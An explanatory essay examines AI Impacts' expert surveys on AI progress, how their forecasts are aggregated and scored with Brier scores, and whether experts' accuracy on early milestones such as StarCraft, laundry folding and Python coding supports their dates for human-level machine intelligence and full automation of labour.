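# Whether experts' predictions of early AI milestones are a guide to their predictions of human-level research and full automation of labour

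## What AI experts are asked to predict, and how a forecast is scored

In surveys, artificial intelligence researchers predict when machines will be able to do particular things. Some questions concern narrow tasks whose completion an outsider can check, such as winning at the computer game StarCraft, folding laundry, or writing a short program. These are *early milestones*. Other questions concern broad outcomes, such as machines doing every job, or all the work of an AI researcher. An answer to one of these is a *distant forecast*, because respondents usually expect the outcome to be decades away.

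The same surveys ask experts to predict early AI milestones, human-level research and full automation of labour, and the dates predicted for the early milestones are now arriving. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the first survey in the main series, anticipated that the outcomes would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are, because respondents expected many milestones within ten years. It is harder to tell whether accuracy on early milestones is also a reason to believe experts about human-level research and full automation of labour. That depends largely on who responded, exactly which questions they answered, and how their predictions are scored.

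### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Its staff select experts by recent publication at leading AI research venues, not by reputation, and write to those they can reach.

| Wave | Answers collected | Where the invited authors had published | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | Two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 352 |
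| 2022 | June–August 2022 | The same two conferences | 738 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six venues, including those two | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six venues | 1,580 |

AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 wave only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The response rate had been 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023.

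Low response rates like these are ordinary for a mass mailing. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, she expected a rate of about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. Her team pays respondents (she mentions $50 each), sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk have less reason to select themselves. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

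A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do, and there is some evidence that they do. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part in 2023, and they expected human-level machines sooner than others did. The published dates are therefore probably a little later than they would have been if everyone had replied. A larger worry is that frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample as a result. Whether this makes the published dates too early or too late is a guess. Portfolio also notes that in a separate study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected much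 less progress than the heads of the leading labs do, but the heads of labs have products to sell, and their views can't be taken as those of their researchers.

A change in respondents also complicates applying the track record from one survey wave to another. The forecasts now old enough to score in any number come from the 352 people who answered in 2016. The latest forecasts for distant milestones come from 1,580 people, at least 1,228 of whom were not among those 352. The track record is therefore more that of a profession sampled twice than of a fixed group of forecasters.

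### What the questions say

A typical early-milestone question is in how many years there will be a 50% chance that AI can feasibly write simple Python code from a specification and some examples. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...", whether or not any lab would choose to. A task can meet this test before anybody has done it, so the lack of a public demonstration does not by itself prove a forecast wrong.

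The 2016 survey included 32 such milestones and the 2023 survey 39. Some are difficult or distant. The 2023 list includes laundry and StarCraft, but also installing the wiring in a house, writing a machine learning paper and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within a decade. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows each person only a few randomly chosen tasks. In 2023 each person saw four, which produced around 250 estimates per task. In 2016 some milestones drew as few as 24 estimates, so few that two or three unusual answers can shift the result by years.

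The first of the broad questions concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). Respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues wrote this definition in 2016 by adapting one from an older survey, which required only that a machine carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. They deliberately made it stricter by covering all tasks and adding the condition on cost. Respondents leave aside tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They consider what is feasible, not what employers would adopt, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

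AI Impacts puts a differently worded question to a separate group of respondents. They first consider the individual occupations of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The question most relevant to human-level research asks when the occupation of AI researcher will be fully automatable. It covers the whole job, so a system that fine-tunes a language model or replicates a published paper, both of which are on the list of milestones, would not settle it. Respondents were also more inclined to leave this question blank than any other. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 people answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, but only 90% of those asked for the number of years until AI researchers become automatable gave a figure.

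After the four occupations, respondents name an existing job that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and predict when that will happen. They are then asked when all occupations will be fully automatable. This milestone, *full automation of labour* (FAOL), is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It seems similar to HLMI, but respondents expect it more than half a century later, a gap discussed in a later section.

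### From individual answers to a single date

A forecast such as "HLMI by 2042" is the result of several steps, each of which affects the date, rather than a direct statement by an expert.

AI Impacts elicits dates in two formats. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, respondents give the number of years after which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* format, they give the probability that it will have happened by the end of each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 25 and 50 in 2016). The formats are logically equivalent, because both identify points on the same curve of rising probability, but they produce different answers. Grace and colleagues found that the random half of 2023 respondents who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while the half who named probabilities reached it after 34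 years, in 2057. Psychological research does not clearly show which format is more accurate, so the analysts combine the two.

The analysts next fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Only two numbers, a shape and a scale, can be adjusted, so the curve will usually miss at least one of the three points. The analysts choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses. Because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, none can represent the view that the event may never happen.

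The last step is to average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event has happened by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the group forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) passes 50%. This is not the average of people's dates. Take three respondents who are each nearly certain of their own year: 2035, 2045 and 2150. The average of the years is about 2077. The averaged curve climbs to one third in 2035 and to two thirds in 2045, so it passes 50% in 2045, and the third respondent could have said 2500 without moving it. The method protects the group date from extreme answers. It also yields a wide curve, since disagreement between people spreads the probability out even where each person is sure. In 2023 the group curve for HLMI stood at 10% in 2027 and at 50% only in 2047.

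For the most distant outcomes, the forecast date depends partly on which curve is fitted to the answers. The 2023 wave's 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 93 years ahead, but the fixed-years questions usually stopped at 50 years. If a respondent in that format gave FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years, the year in which their curve reaches 50% is extrapolated using the gamma formula, not stated by the respondent. Tom Adamczewski has reworked the 2023 answers and published open-source code that lets anyone repeat the analysis with different choices, as AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

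The margins of error on such curves narrowed between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues caution that this happened because the sample was larger, which let them estimate the average opinion more precisely, and not because opinions had converged. A precise average can still be a poor forecast, and they point out that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting. Grace describes the results as rough estimates.

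### How to score a forecast

A forecast becomes a *resolved forecast* once its outcome is known. To score a date, the scorer first turns it into a probability by picking a deadline and reading off the group curve how likely the event was to have happened by then. The scorer then compares that probability with what happened. A 50% date is the date by which respondents think the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a survey gives each of ten milestones exactly a 50% chance by the end of 2026, the respondents expect about five to be feasible by then. If all ten were feasible, that would show that the respondents had been too cautious.

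The usual measure is the *Brier score*, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. One writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, takes the gap between the forecast and that number, squares it, and averages over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Squaring the error makes confident mistakes count for more. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while one who gives it 60% scores 0.36. Suppose a researcher gave three tasks a 90%, a 70% and a 40% chance of being feasible by some year, and only the first two were feasible by then. The table compares the scores of these invented forecasts with those of two mechanical rules.

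| | Forecast | Outcome | Researcher's squared gap | Rule: always say 50% | Rule: everything happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Task B | 70% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Task C | 40% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.087** | **0.25** | **0.333** |

The mechanical rules are *baselines*. A score means little without one, because some sets of questions are easier than others. When nearly every task on a list becomes feasible, anybody who says "yes" to everything will score well, so an expert shows skill only by doing better than that. Here the researcher beats both rules. But if a second judge decides that task C was feasible, the researcher's score worsens to 0.153 and the rule that everything happens scores a perfect 0. A single disputed verdict can therefore reverse the ranking when there are only three forecasts, and this is less likely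 but still possible with thirty.

A Brier score reflects both *calibration* and *discrimination*, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies, so about 30% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that do not. Suppose six of ten tasks become feasible. A forecaster who says 60% for every task is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, since she has no idea which six it will be, and she scores 0.24. Another forecaster says 30% for each of the six that succeed and 10% for each of the four that fail. He has sorted the tasks perfectly, but 30% is far too low for tasks that all succeed, so he scores 0.298, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% for every task.

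The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take such a score apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it is the same for everybody who answers the same questions. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298. If there were reason to think the second forecaster would keep making the same error, a reader could correct for it by treating his 30% as a near-certain yes and his 10% as a near-certain no. The first forecaster's answers can't be corrected this way because they don't rank the events by likelihood. So when early forecasts are used to judge distant ones, it matters a good deal whether experts misjudged the general pace of progress or misjudged which tasks were hard.

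Distant forecasts offer very little to score so far. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and it did not. The squared gap between their forecast and the outcome is 0.01. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001, and one of 30% would have scored 0.09. All three scores are good, and a single outcome cannot show which forecaster understood the matter best.

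### The latest distant dates

Portfolio reports that respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. A year earlier, the date for HLMI was 2047. The respondents answered in December 2024, so they hadn't seen any of the systems released in the following two years.

Other groups have forecast when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive, a term whose definition varies between surveys. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. That assumption makes the median earlier. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 has a conditional median of 2050, because 30% is half of 60%.

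A looser definition produces much earlier dates. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers online in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. With a sample of that size, each percentage could easily be off by eight points, and the poll deserves far less weight than the large surveys. It does show how much the answers depend on the definition, because nobody could say that HLMI, which requires machines to do every task at lower cost, already exists.

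Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which is a different event from HLMI or FAOL.

| Who | When they answered | What they dated | Middle date |
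|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers (a subset answered) | December 2024 | FAOL: machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2026 | AGI, on the condition that it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
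| Cybernews poll, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

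## The argument from early milestones to distant forecasts

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that machines will reach HLMI by 2042 or FAOL by 2098. Readers deciding now whether to believe those dates have to judge the forecasters by other evidence, most obviously their forecasts of early milestones. The essayist Scott Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that, although forecasts of an AI that can do everything people do can't be graded yet, one can check whether the same forecasters did well on other advances, whether their answers agree with one another, and how far the answers have moved over the years.

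*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of "resolved forecasts for calibration" among the field's weaknesses. RAND published the study, which language models mostly drafted and the human researchers checked and revised. The criticism is clearly right about forecasts of AGI itself. But people who forecast AGI have also made forecasts about earlier milestones, such as AI playing StarCraft and writing school essays, and some of those have resolved. The dispute is over whether those results can be used to calibrate their AGI forecasts.

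### Where the argument comes from

Grace and colleagues raised the idea in the closing paragraph of their paper on the 2016 survey, where they asked why anyone should think that AI experts can foresee progress in AI. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts on politics predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations, and noted that AI research might be even harder to predict because it relies on breakthroughs. But they also noted that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular, that AI performance at games and computer vision has shown similar trends, and that averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy. They added that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, which would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

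That sentence doesn't mention HLMI or full automation, so readers have to infer the step from early milestones to distant outcomes. It also implies that there is evidence about individuals, but the surveys provide little, because each person predicts dates for only a few milestones and few people answer twice. Alexander counts 45 repeat respondents among the roughly 740 people in the 2022 wave. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes how another team recontacted people from the 2016 survey for a new one that covered both near-term milestones and human-level machine intelligence. Such a panel can link a person's predictions of early milestones to their distant forecasts, though the record on early milestones is still short for each person.

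Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explicitly argued from early milestones to distant forecasts. He scored the median answer to each of the 32 milestones. Because different people had answered about different milestones, his score measures the accuracy of the group rather than of any individual. He judged that accuracy on the early milestones is probably "somewhat informative" about accuracy on the distant questions, but included the caveat that it is "not apparent" that one predicts the other. He knew of some evidence that forecasting skill generalises across topics, but of none either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good at long-term forecasting.

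The two remarks are compatible, because evidence can support a conclusion even when its strength is unknown. Levermore therefore asked for only a slight shift of opinion towards the experts. When he stretched or shrank all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5, their scores got worse, and he inferred that readers should put slightly less trust in estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or farther than the experts' own. For the 2016 forecast of HLMI in 45 years, that means slightly less trust in dates outside the range of 30 to 67.5 years ahead, roughly 2046 to 2083. But respondents in the same survey put full automation of labour 122 years ahead, 2.7 times as far. If the two questions concern nearly the same event, the experts' second answer is well outside the range around their first.

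### Checking an astronomer by an eclipse

The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the general case for track records in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson who cannot judge a subject can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. The layperson might weigh the experts' arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, check their credentials, or look for a motive to mislead. Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence, but they raise a puzzle because checking an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, which a layperson by definition does not.

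Goldman's solution is that laypeople can later check some statements that they can't check at first. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an untrained person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone is repeatedly right about statements of this kind, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has information and a method that others lack. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation when a question has very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

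Early milestones fit this account in that laypeople can check forecasts they could not have made themselves. In 2016 a layperson could not tell when a program would write a decent school essay, but by 2023 anyone could ask a chatbot for one and read it. AI forecasts are much less precise than eclipse predictions, however. Astronomers predict the day of an eclipse, while the survey date for a milestone is the middle of a wide range of possible dates. A person who guesses whether a task will be feasible by some deadline also has an even chance of being right, so ruling out luck takes many milestones but only a few eclipses.

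Whether accurate early predictions support distant ones depends largely on whether the same method produced both. An astronomer calculates next year's eclipse and the eclipse of 2130 from the same laws of motion, so getting the first right directly tests the calculation behind the second. Survey respondents give dates without showing how they reached them, and many may have no settled method. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

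The eclipse example also involves only one subject. A closer parallel to AI timelines would be an astronomer with a good record on eclipses who predicts when people will build a city on Mars. She knows some relevant things, but the answer also depends on money, politics and engineering. Goldman defines an expert partly by the ability to answer new questions within a domain, which leaves open whether folding laundry and doing every human job belong to the same domain. He also gives the example of people who can repeatedly say what will repair a broken car or air conditioner. AI researchers have a similar record of making systems work. This shows that they know how to build AI, but they could know that without knowing when others will finish building something far harder.

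A large number of experts may not make up for a thin record, as Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no support, however many they are. AI researchers are not like those followers, but Goldman notes that people in one field commonly take their views from the same few sources. Agreement among 1,580 researchers who read the same papers is much weaker evidence than agreement among 1,580 independent witnesses. The milestones overlap in a similar way. Alexander reports that his judges credited a single product, ChatGPT, with meeting five of them, so those five outcomes are not five separate tests.

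### The six premises

To get from a good record on early milestones to belief in the distant dates, one has to accept six things:

1. Outsiders can score the early forecasts fairly.
2. The scores show skill.
3. An expert with a better early record is a better judge of the distant question.
4. Skill at forecasting a few years ahead lasts over several decades.
5. The distant forecasts come from the same coherent judgement as the early ones.
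6. Skill with narrow tasks carries over to broad outcomes.

Scoring the predictions fairly is hard because the survey questions concern feasibility. Levermore counted a milestone only if somebody had publicly met it, and he accepts that this probably made his count too low. His method does not distinguish a task that no leading lab has attempted from one that every lab has failed at.

Fair scores may still reflect something other than skill. Alexander suggests an explanation based on Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Respondents may likewise pick a distance that sounds reasonable. Someone who says "six years" about any task that seems hard but possible would answer 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though the same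 habit produced both. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the typical milestone date had moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to fixed distances. The result is consistent with some real knowledge mixed with a good deal of habit, although news about AI could also have moved the dates. If the habit happened to match the pace of progress after 2016, that would be no reason to trust the distance that the same people give for HLMI.

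The claim that experts with better records have better judgment is about differences between experts. It would be false of a skilled group if its members' scores differed because of luck, and with four forecasts each, luck could explain much of the difference. The claim could still be true of a group of poor forecasters if some were reliably better than others.

The length of a forecast's horizon is separate from the breadth of its question, though the two are easy to confuse because HLMI is both distant and broad. A forecast of the share of office tasks that AI can do in two years would be broad but near, while some of the 2016 milestones are narrow but distant. Levermore's table gives a median of 35 years for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 50 years for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Forecasts like these can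 be used to test whether skill lasts over long horizons, separately from the effect of breadth.

Coherence concerns how people arrive at their answers. A researcher might date a coding milestone from knowledge of current work in the lab, but date the automation of all jobs from a general feeling about the future. Accuracy on the first would then be no evidence of accuracy on the second, even if horizon and breadth made no difference. Grace and colleagues (2025) question the accuracy of the answers because people disagree so widely that few can be near the truth, and because small changes in wording move the dates a long way. They allow that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. However, averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions, so wording that pushes everyone towards later dates will make the average later too.

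### Four conclusions of different strength

People who cite the early record may want to draw quite different conclusions from it, and some need far less than others.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Distrust experts who did badly | Fair scoring, and some reason to think that these experts are no better at the distant question than at the early ones |
| Shift the distant dates by the measured error | Fair scoring, early answers that carry some information, one coherent judgement behind early and distant answers, and an error that recurs over longer horizons and on broader questions |
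| Choose between experts | Fair scoring, differences in score too large for luck, and a better early record that marks a better judge of the distant question |
| Accept the distant dates | Fair scoring, skill, one coherent judgement, and skill that carries over to longer horizons and to broader questions |

If an expert cannot predict which tasks AI will manage in the next three years, there should be a special reason to trust their forecast for the next thirty. Grace and colleagues may have given one in their paper on the 2016 survey, where they wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but progress over longer periods has been impressively regular in many fields. Chance may decide whether a lab turns to Angry Birds this year or never, but have little influence on the general level of AI in 2050. An expert who follows the long-run trend could therefore do badly on the milestones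 and still be right about HLMI.

Correcting the distant forecasts requires knowing whether the experts' error is a fixed number of years or a proportion of the time they predicted. Suppose the milestones that experts put ten years ahead arrived after eight. Their predictions were two years too long, or 25% too long. Subtracting two years moves the latest HLMI date from 2042 to 2040 and FAOL from 2098 to 2096. Dividing the distance from 2024 by 1.25 instead gives 2038 for HLMI and 2083 for FAOL. The early record alone is not enough to choose between these corrections, since they are identical at a distance of ten years. Alexander opposes correcting experts' dates for supposed biases. He argues that many of the experts have already tried to allow for their own errors, and that a critic usually replaces hundreds of considered guesses with one made on the spot. His objection is weaker when someone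 has measured the error. But he found no consistent bias in the 2016 dates and a strong bias towards lateness in the 2022 dates, so the size of the correction depends on which survey wave is used.

A track record that identified the better forecasters would change the expected date of HLMI by decades. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America gave it an even chance within 74. The usual marks of authority don't narrow the gap, because Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's date for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. The track record would only have to show that some experts' dates are better than others',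 even if none are good.

Accepting the experts' dates is the most demanding conclusion, because a failure at any one of the five points in the table's last row would undermine it. People can still use the dates without accepting them on the strength of the early record, as Alexander does. He thinks the experts' forecasts are poor, but better than no information and probably better than whatever date a sceptical reader would substitute. In 2023 he used a working range of 10 to 40 years, with room for error on both sides.

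### How far a good record should move belief

A small calculation shows how much depends on the link between early skill and distant reliability. Let S be the claim that the experts are skilled at forecasting early milestones, and R the claim that their distant forecast is reliable, meaning close enough to the truth to plan by. Then

P(R) = P(R if S) × P(S) + P(R if not S) × [1 − P(S)]

Suppose a reader initially gives S a 50% probability, and the early record raises it to 80%. The numbers below are invented, and the two rows differ only in how strongly the reader thinks early skill bears on the distant question.

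| Link between early skill and distant reliability | R if skilled | R if not skilled | Trust in the distant forecast before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | 45% | 66% |

In the first row, trust after seeing the record is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.38. In the second it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.66. The same evidence moves one reader by 3 percentage points and the other by 21, and both have reasoned correctly. The general rule is

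change in trust = change in P(S) × [P(R if S) − P(R if not S)]

Better scoring of early milestones can affect only the first factor. Even if the reader with the weak link became certain that the experts are skilled, this reader's trust in the distant forecast would rise no higher than 40%. Raising it further would require evidence about horizons, coherence or breadth.

The first factor also needs strong evidence. For belief in skill to rise from 50% to 80%, its odds must go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the record must be four times as likely if the experts are skilled as if they are not. Suppose that unskilled experts who simply name reasonable-sounding time spans would produce an equally good record half as often as skilled experts would. The record is then only twice as likely with skill as without it, so belief in skill rises only to 67%. Trust in the distant forecasts rises from 35% to 37% with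 the weak link and from 45% to 57% with the strong one.

The second factor shrinks quickly when several conditions must all hold. Suppose a reader would adopt the strong link if skill lasts over long horizons, one coherent judgement lies behind all the answers, and skill carries over from narrow to broad questions. If any of these fails, the reader thinks early skill is worthless for the distant question. If each condition is 70% likely and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The difference that skill makes then falls from 70 points to 24, and the record moves trust by 7 points. Independence is probably too pessimistic, though, because someone with a well-worked-out model of AI progress is more likely than others both to be coherent and to stay accurate over long periods.

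The rule also applies when the record is bad. If a bad record lowers belief in skill from 50% to 20%, trust falls by 3 points with the weak link and by 21 with the strong one. A critic who says that the good record of 2016 has no bearing on HLMI cannot consistently use the bad record of 2022 to discredit the HLMI date. It is more defensible to say that early skill is necessary but not sufficient for distant reliability. On that view, R might be 40% likely with skill and impossible without it. Proof that the experts lack skill would then reduce trust to zero, while proof that they have it would raise trust no higher than 40%.

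The calculation treats the early record only as evidence about the experts, but a milestone that arrives sooner than they expected is also evidence about AI. It may mean that progress has sped up, which would be a reason to expect HLMI earlier regardless of who made the forecasts. A reader who brings the distant dates forward for that reason, and then again by the experts' full measured error, could overcorrect, because much of that error may reflect the same speed-up.

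## Deciding which early forecasts have come true

Using early milestones to judge experts' distant forecasts assumes that outsiders can score the early forecasts fairly. To do that, they have to decide what each question meant, and the survey gives little help. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, shows that each respondent forecast when AI would be able to do four tasks, in a survey meant to take about 12 minutes. It doesn't name anyone to judge whether AI can do a task, and for most tasks it gives no test. AI Impacts seems to have expected respondents to interpret the task questions differently, because it asked a small random group of them how they had done so.

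### What counts as feasible

The survey asks what a leading lab could build within a year. A public success shows that a task meets this standard, but judges who rely on public evidence will miss tasks that a lab has done in private and tasks that labs could do but haven't tried. Their count is therefore best read as a minimum.

The year allowed for building the system also complicates the dates. Levermore judged the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, but used what respondents had forecast for the first five and a half. If a task became feasible at the end of that period and a lab started on it at once, the result should have appeared by the time he looked. The extra year allows for building time, but not for labs keeping results secret or having no interest in the task. Levermore suggests that future surveys ask what will have happened rather than what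 will be feasible, because the answers would be easier to score. Respondents would then also have to predict which projects labs will choose to pursue, which is a different skill from judging what is technically possible.

### The verdicts of 2023

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks: grouping unfamiliar images, reconstructing a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, sorting long lists, writing simple Python code, answering three kinds of factual question, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and playing poker at championship level. He was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9, so they were slightly too optimistic if the true number was 7 and much too cautious if it was 15.

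Alexander graded the same list and judged that AI had achieved eleven of the tasks, Levermore's ten plus the high-school history essay. The two men agreed on 31 of 32 verdicts, but they had exchanged comments on their gradings, so they were not independent judges.

A few disputed verdicts can noticeably change the experts' score. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) first gave them a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he decided that AI had not met the StarCraft milestone after all, but had met the one for explaining game play. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the score worsened to 0.21. The whole change came from explaining game play, to which his method assigned a forecast of 10%. Counting it as met raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. StarCraft made no difference because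 its forecast was 50%, which contributes a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. Accepting Alexander's verdict on the essay would add another 0.025 and bring the score to about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task.

Some disputes about whether a forecast has come true depend on the meaning of one word. In the Python question, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted. Language models that write code have trained on large amounts of public code, which includes many sorting programs. These models don't qualify if "given" covers training, but they do if it covers only what the system receives when it does the task. The second reading seems more natural, because the system in the StarCraft question is likewise "given a video of the screen", and that wording doesn't rule out practice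 beforehand.

Scoring forecasts from the short labels in summary tables can also mislead, because some labels describe a different task from the one in the survey question. Alexander's table describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but respondents were asked about folding as well as the *median* employee of a clothing store. Levermore's table has "generate video from a photograph", but the question asks for a 3D model, made from a video, that is good enough to show the scene from a substantially different angle.

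Later respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than the judges did. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in their later surveys, including any they thought AI had already achieved. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, and Alexander reports that all three of his judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. Yet respondents in 2022 did not expect the milestone until 2027. Perhaps they hadn't heard of Pluribus, or perhaps they thought that winning the World Series takes more than beating a few professionals. Alexander did not think they were simply confused by questions about things already done, because they gave similarly distant dates for tasks that ChatGPT achieved only months after the survey.

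### Six hard cases in late 2026

The 2023 verdicts are more than three years old, so any "no" needs to be checked again. The table covers six tasks on which a verdict is difficult or would be especially informative. The forecasts are the median answers reported in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Half the respondents gave the years and the other half gave the percentages.

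| Task | Years until an even chance | Chance of being feasible by mid-2026 | Verdict in early 2023 | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | Unmet | Open |
| StarCraft | 5 | 70% | Unmet | Open |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | 55% | Unmet | Open |
| Translation | 7 | 50% | Unmet | Open |
| Putnam competition | 35 | 5% | Unmet | Met |
| Publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | Unmet | Open |

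**Angry Birds.** The task is to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". This was already the goal of an annual AI competition, and respondents thought it 90% likely within six years. Alexander found that it was the only 2016 forecast to miss the experts' 90% range. The game has simple inputs and a clear score, which suits systems that learn by trial and error, so the forecast probably missed because no leading lab made a serious attempt. The competition results don't show what a lab with a far larger budget could build in a year. The task has probably been feasible by the survey's definition for some time, but nobody has tested this.

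**StarCraft.** A system must "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" while seeing only what is on the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players in 2019, but it did not beat the very best of them more than half the time, and it received data from the game instead of a picture. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act so that speed would not decide the matches. Without that limit, and with image recognition added, it might well have passed. The verdict depends on whether "the best" means leading professionals or the single best player, and on whether a fair match requires human speed, which the question does not specify.

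**Folding laundry.** A robot has to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Video of a robot folding shirts is weak evidence, because the robot must match both quality and speed. A fair test would time it against shop staff on the same pile. A robot that met this standard would have obvious buyers, so lack of interest is a less plausible explanation for a missing result here than for Angry Birds. If nobody can show such a robot, the task is probably hard.

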